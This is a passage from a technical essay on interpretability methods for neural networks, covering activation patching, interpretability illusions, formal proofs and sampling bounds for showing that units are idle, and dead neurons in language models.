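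When causes are redundant, Mueller recommends greedy searches over sets of components and interventions in both directions. In the duplicate network, an experimenter can start at x = 0, where the output is 0, and patch in either unit's activation from x = 1. Either patch alone raises the output to 1, which reveals both units. The two directions can give very different results. For the name mover L9H9 in GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching its activation from the original prompt into a corrupted prompt raised the margin by 2.58, while patching in the other direction lowered it by only 0.29.

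Patching in both directions still misses the backup unit because its activation is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. Mueller's proposal includes injecting a high activation into an inactive component. This would reveal the backup unit, since setting h₂ to 1 at x = 0 raises the output to 1. But an injected activation can also affect the output through a connection that the network never uses.

### Effects through unused pathways

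Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this opposite error in 2023. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, discuss their example, a network with three hidden units:

a = x, b = 0, c = x, y = 2b + c.

Only unit c carries the signal from the input to the output. Unit a responds to the input but has no effect on the output, and unit b is always 0, although it could affect the output if it were active.

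Suppose an experimenter runs the network at x = 0 and patches in activations from x = 1. Patching a or b alone does nothing, while patching c raises the output from 0 to 1. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, instead of a single unit. One such direction weights a and b equally. Between the two inputs, a + b rises from 0 to 1. Patching along the direction reproduces this rise but leaves a − b unchanged, so it sets a and b to 0.5 each. The output rises to 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it would if the experimenter had patched all three units. The variation in a has activated the connection from b, and c has not changed.

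Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, they found that patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can be evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The connection from b to the output exists, but the two groups disagree about whether finding it tells us anything worthwhile about how the network works.

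The problem is more likely when an algorithm chooses the direction. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output, and patching that direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole internal state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a negative effect. For example, if a patch changes the state by (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (1, 1), patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207.

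Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching the entire last internal state before the output has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Directions trained with the usual objective, which rewards making the desired output more likely, typically had 1.6 to 3 times this effect, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the median difference was only 3%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

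At 4,300 of 18,221 locations in earlier layers of six smaller models, the learned direction affected the output although patching the whole state had no clear positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Freezing the attention weights removed three quarters of the total effect, so the effects depended largely on changing which words the model attended to.

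In one movie review, for example, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the learned direction had 86%. Patching the learned direction made the last word attend more strongly to "cherished", which the ordinary change from a positive to a negative review did not do. With the attention weights frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%.

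Patching the whole state is a useful comparison, but like any other single intervention, it can miss redundant causes. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each location together with one other part of the same layer. This would reveal a pair of duplicates such as h₁ and h₂, but not three or more components that can all replace one another. So the network may still use a location even if patching the whole state there has no effect.

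If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that doesn't prove that the pathway is unused. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, and they judged it faithful to the model's computation. In their three-unit example, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

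### When some effective intervention is too little

By Woodward's definition, b is a cause of y, because setting b to 1 raises y by 2. This shows that y depends on b, but not that b contributes to y when the network processes an input. When the definition is criticized as too permissive, the usual reply is to count only the values that a variable takes on real inputs. Under that restriction b is irrelevant, since it is always 0.

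The same restriction also excludes the backup unit h₂ = ReLU(x − 2h₁), which is 0 on every input while the network is intact. Like b, h₂ is a dead unit over the whole domain, but ablating h₁ at x = 1 raises h₂ to 1, and h₂ then sustains the output. No change to the input or to another unit changes b.

An account of causal work that includes the backup h₂ but not b must cover cases where other components fail but the network still sets the unit's own value. An engineer who plans to remove several units needs such an account, because removing h₂ is safe only while h₁ remains. Someone who wants to know how the intact network produced its output at x = 1 can leave out both b and h₂, even though some intervention on each would have changed the output.

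## Tests that can establish that a unit is idle

An experimenter can establish that a unit is idle only after specifying which changes to the unit to consider, on which inputs, and what happens to the other units. The table lists six claims specified this way, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim | Evidence that establishes it |
|---|---|
| Small changes to the unit don't affect the output on this input | A derivative that is exactly zero throughout an interval around the unit's current value |
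| One particular replacement value doesn't affect the output on this input | One rerun with that value |
| No value in a given range affects the output on this input | A proof that the output is constant over the range |
| Removing the unit doesn't affect the output on any input in a dataset | A rerun for every input in the dataset |
| Removing the unit doesn't affect the output on any input in a domain | A proof that covers every input in the domain |
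| Removing the unit together with certain others doesn't affect the output | A joint ablation on each input of interest, or a proof that allows for the other removals |

When the input is fixed and only one unit's value h varies, the output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of h. The unit is therefore idle on that input over a range of values if the output is the same at both ends of the range and at every corner in between. In the veto network at x = 2, for example, the output is ReLU(1 − 2h), whose only corner is at h = 0.5. The output is 0 at both h = 0.5 and h = 3, so changing h within that range has no effect. Over the range from 0 to 3, h does affect the output, because the output is 1 at h = 0. In an analytic network, if the derivative with respect to h is exactly zero throughout one interval, the output is the same for every value of h on that input.

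### A proof by bounds

Suppose that a network contains the unit h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and that both inputs always lie between 0 and 1. The pre-activation is largest when both inputs are 1:

x₁ + x₂ − 3 ≤ 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

The activation is therefore 0 on every input in the domain, so deleting the unit cannot change any output. This one-line calculation covers infinitely many inputs and does not require running the network.

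The unit is safe to delete whatever the rest of the network does with h. This is true even if h feeds the output with a weight of 1,000, which makes dy/dh 1,000. But it depends on the input domain. If the network receives pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the unit can fire.

Verification programs apply the same reasoning layer by layer, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains. The program uses the range of each input to calculate a range for every unit in the first layer, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. To find the largest possible pre-activation, it can take the top of the range for each incoming activation with a positive weight and the bottom for each with a negative weight. If the result is zero or less, the unit is inactive over the whole domain. If the smallest possible pre-activation is above zero, the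 unit is always active. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and the unit counts as unstable.

These ranges can be too wide. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and take

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(1 − x), k = ReLU(a + b − 1.5).

Since a + b is always 1, the pre-activation of k is always −0.5. But a and b each range from 0 to 1, so a program that uses only their ranges gets an upper bound of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and cannot rule out that k fires. The program can rule it out by splitting the domain at x = 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 1, so the upper bound falls to 0. The bound is also 0 on the other half, which proves that k never fires.

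The number of cases can grow very quickly in a large network because each unstable ReLU may be on or off. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) puts the worst-case number for U unstable units at 2^U or more, which is over a billion for thirty units. Slack in one layer's bounds also carries into the next, so the bounds tend to leave more units undecided in a deep network. Programs can often discard many cases at once, but *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in general.

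### Deleting units without loss

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) uses such proofs to shrink networks without changing any output on the domain. Its algorithm represents the state of each ReLU with a binary variable, and a solver searches for the largest pre-activation that a given unit can reach. The solver can often stop before finding this maximum, because a negative upper bound is enough to prove that the unit is inactive, and a single input with a positive pre-activation is enough to disprove it.

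The algorithm was tested on classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 units each. It could not remove any units from the 93 networks trained without a penalty on large weights. With 100 units per layer, a mild penalty allowed it to remove about 30 of the 200 units on average, and accuracy was 98.14%, compared with 98.00% without the penalty. Provably removable units may therefore be rare unless training encourages them.

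A unit that an engineer can remove this way is not always idle. The algorithm also removes an always-active unit if its incoming weights are a combination of those of other always-active units, and it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The adjustment is mathematically exact, but rounding can change the network's outputs. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that 32-bit arithmetic changed a classifier's scores by about 0.00003 after a similar rewriting.

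Provably inactive units are also safe to delete together. Each contributes zero, so deleting one doesn't change any other unit's pre-activation, and *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) uses this fact to remove all of them in one pass. Deleting an active unit, however, can invalidate the proofs. In the backup network with x between 0 and 1, the pre-activation of h₂ is x − 2h₁ = −x, so h₂ is provably inactive. But the proof assumes that h₁ equals x, and ablating h₁ makes that assumption false.

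If a program uses only the fact that h₁ lies between 0 and 1, its upper bound for the pre-activation of h₂ is 1, so it doesn't certify h₂. The advantage of these cruder bounds is that any unit they do certify stays inactive even when an experimenter sets earlier units to other values within their ranges. This includes ablating those earlier units to zero, if their ranges include zero.

### Circuits with guarantees

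Many units that hardly matter will fail a test that requires them to be inactive everywhere. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that removing everything outside a circuit at once changes the output by no more than a set tolerance. They give the same input to the full network and to a copy in which the components outside the circuit are fixed at zero, and a verifier checks that the outputs stay within the tolerance for every input in a small region around given images. To find the circuit, they start with the full network, remove one component at a time, and put it back if the proof fails.

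For comparison, they ran the same search but tested each removal only on sampled inputs. The table shows how many of the circuits from this search stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. All of the proved circuits did. Size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and of filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Tested circuits that hold over the region | Size when tested | Size when proved | Time when tested | Time when proved |
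|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits are slightly larger, which suggests that testing on samples discarded some components that matter elsewhere in the region. These regions are small, so the failures occurred close to images like those in the tests.

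Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against all the activations that the excluded components can have over a region of inputs, because a proof with those components fixed at zero doesn't cover other replacement values. Among the MNIST circuits found by ordinary testing, 58% of those found by setting the excluded components to zero met this standard, as did 56% of those found by setting them to averages.

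Hadad and colleagues also point out that a search that removes one component at a time can keep a group of components that is jointly idle. In their example, a circuit computes the exclusive or of x₂ and two copies of x₁. Exclusive or outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the copies cancel and the output is always x₂. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both changes nothing. With duplicate units, by contrast, an experimenter can remove either one but not both. They prove that their search leaves no such jointly idle group if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds.

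All of these networks are small image models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 Small, but it concerns something else. They run a circuit-finding method many times on random parts of a dataset and count how often it includes each component. If more than a share τ of the runs agree, the combined verdict is certain, at a chosen level of confidence, to survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

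r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

and p is the probability of dropping each example from a run. With τ and p both at 0.9, r is 4.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate on unfamiliar images. This is good evidence that the method filters out accidents of the dataset, but not that the excluded components are idle. If the underlying method ranks components by their gradients, and a unit is saturated on every example, every run will exclude that unit, and the certificate will guarantee that its exclusion is stable even if the unit affects the output.

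### What a run of null results shows

When a proof is out of reach, an experimenter can test a sample of inputs. Suppose that ablating a unit changes the output on a fraction q of all inputs. The probability of seeing no change on n independently drawn inputs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

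because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No effect on 1,000 inputs therefore means that effects occur on at most about 0.3% of inputs.

This bound applies only to inputs from the same source, and to the replacement and measure of change the experimenter used. In the test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, noise in the third number never changed the predicted class in a million sequences, so by the 3/n rule such noise changes it in at most about 3 sequences per million. The bound doesn't cover larger changes to that number, or changes in the network's exact score.

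The bound also limits only how often effects occur, not how large they are, and it applies to one unit chosen in advance. If an experimenter tests 10,000 units on 300 inputs each, and every unit has an effect on 1% of inputs, about 500 units will show no effect. To be 95% confident about all 10,000 units at once, the experimenter would have to use a bound of about 12/n instead of 3/n.

### Patching random subsets

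Kramár and colleagues propose a sampling test that covers all the components that rank low in a gradient-based search. They first rank the components with AtP\*, which corrects attribution patching for saturated attention and cancelling effects, and set aside those at the top, such as the first 1,024. Then they patch random subsets of the rest, with each component equally likely to be included. They estimate a component's effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it, so every run contributes to the estimate for each component.

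The spread of the measurements gives an upper bound on the effect of any component the search missed. The bound is the smallest effect size that the data rule out for all remaining components, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence. On one prompt pair where AtP\* had missed an important component, the test revealed it reasonably early. On a set of prompts where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling with more runs. The bound never reaches zero, so the test can show that the remaining effects are small but not that they are absent.

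The test assumes that patching a subset of components has roughly the sum of their separate effects. When this is false, the estimate for a component can differ from the effect of patching it alone. The difference can be useful, as with the duplicate units in y = min(1, 2h₁ + 2h₂) at x = 1. Suppose each unit has a 10% chance of being in a subset, and patching sets it to 0. Patching h₁ alone has no effect. But one in ten of the subsets that include h₁ also includes h₂, and patching both lowers the output by 1, so the estimate for h₁ is −0.1. With a lower chance of inclusion, the estimate would be closer to zero and the effect easier to miss.

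The bound applies to the average effect over a set of prompts. Kramár and colleagues note that a component can have a small average effect but a strong effect on a single prompt, for example if it responds to a particular name.

### Dead units in language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons fired in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU units, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Such neurons were common only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

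Deleting all these neurons would not change the model's output on any of that text, but they might still fire on other text. If the tokens were independent, the 3/n rule would imply that a dead neuron fires on fewer than about one token in 7 million. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the evidence is weaker.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be unable to fire, or may respond to patterns too rare to have occurred in the data. The second explanation is plausible because many other neurons in these layers are highly specialised. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each detect one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. A neuron like this would look dead if its tokens were missing from the data.

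Smaller samples are more likely to make a unit look idle when it isn't. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that units silent on a batch of 8,192 tokens could become active again later in training. After an early stage of training, though, silence on a batch was strong evidence that the model did not need the unit.

If a network will only ever receive inputs from its training data, a ReLU unit that is inactive on all of those inputs is idle. *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* describes networks that each store an image by mapping a pixel's position to its colour. About 42% of the ReLU units in these networks were inactive at every training point. These units are idle if the networks are evaluated only at those points. If someone enlarges an image, the network also has to compute colours at points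 between the original ones, and some of the units might fire there.

GELU and SiLU units rarely output exactly zero, so "dead" needs a different definition for them. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count such a neuron as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across a dataset. In the first layer, 21.5% of neurons were dead by this definition in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but at most 0.05% were in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which use SiLU. OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, had 23.4% under the stricter definition of always outputting zero. Deleting a neuron that is dead only in the looser sense may change the model's output.

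In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, using four datasets (two of web data, one of code and one of mathematics). They found about 5,630 dead neurons among the model's 524,288, and more than 99% of those 5,630 were dead on all four datasets. This makes it less likely that the neurons specialise in a kind of text that one dataset lacks.

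Dewulf and colleagues count a neuron as dead if its activations are small compared with the rest of its layer and the training gradients for its incoming weights are also very small. These gradients can be small because the neuron is saturated or because it already does its job well, so the definition cannot by itself show that a neuron is idle. They call the result preliminary and say it is hard to distinguish dead neurons from neurons that represent stable features in a finished model. Ablating the 5,630 neurons together and measuring the change in the output would be a more direct test.

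### When a search for an effect stalls

An experimenter may also follow the gradient to search for a change that affects the output, and conclude that there is none when the search fails. Research on image classifiers shows why this is risky. A tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers usually search for such changes by following the gradient. Some proposed defences seemed to work because these searches failed.

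Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, which were missing, incorrect, random, or too small or large to guide a search. The pixels still influenced the classification. The researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, using search methods that did not depend on the masked gradients.

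Gradients may be uninformative if random changes succeed where a gradient-guided search fails, or if the search does no better when it may make larger changes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't always appear, so their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are informative. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because they came with proofs. A proof covers every change within its stated limits, including any that a search would miss.
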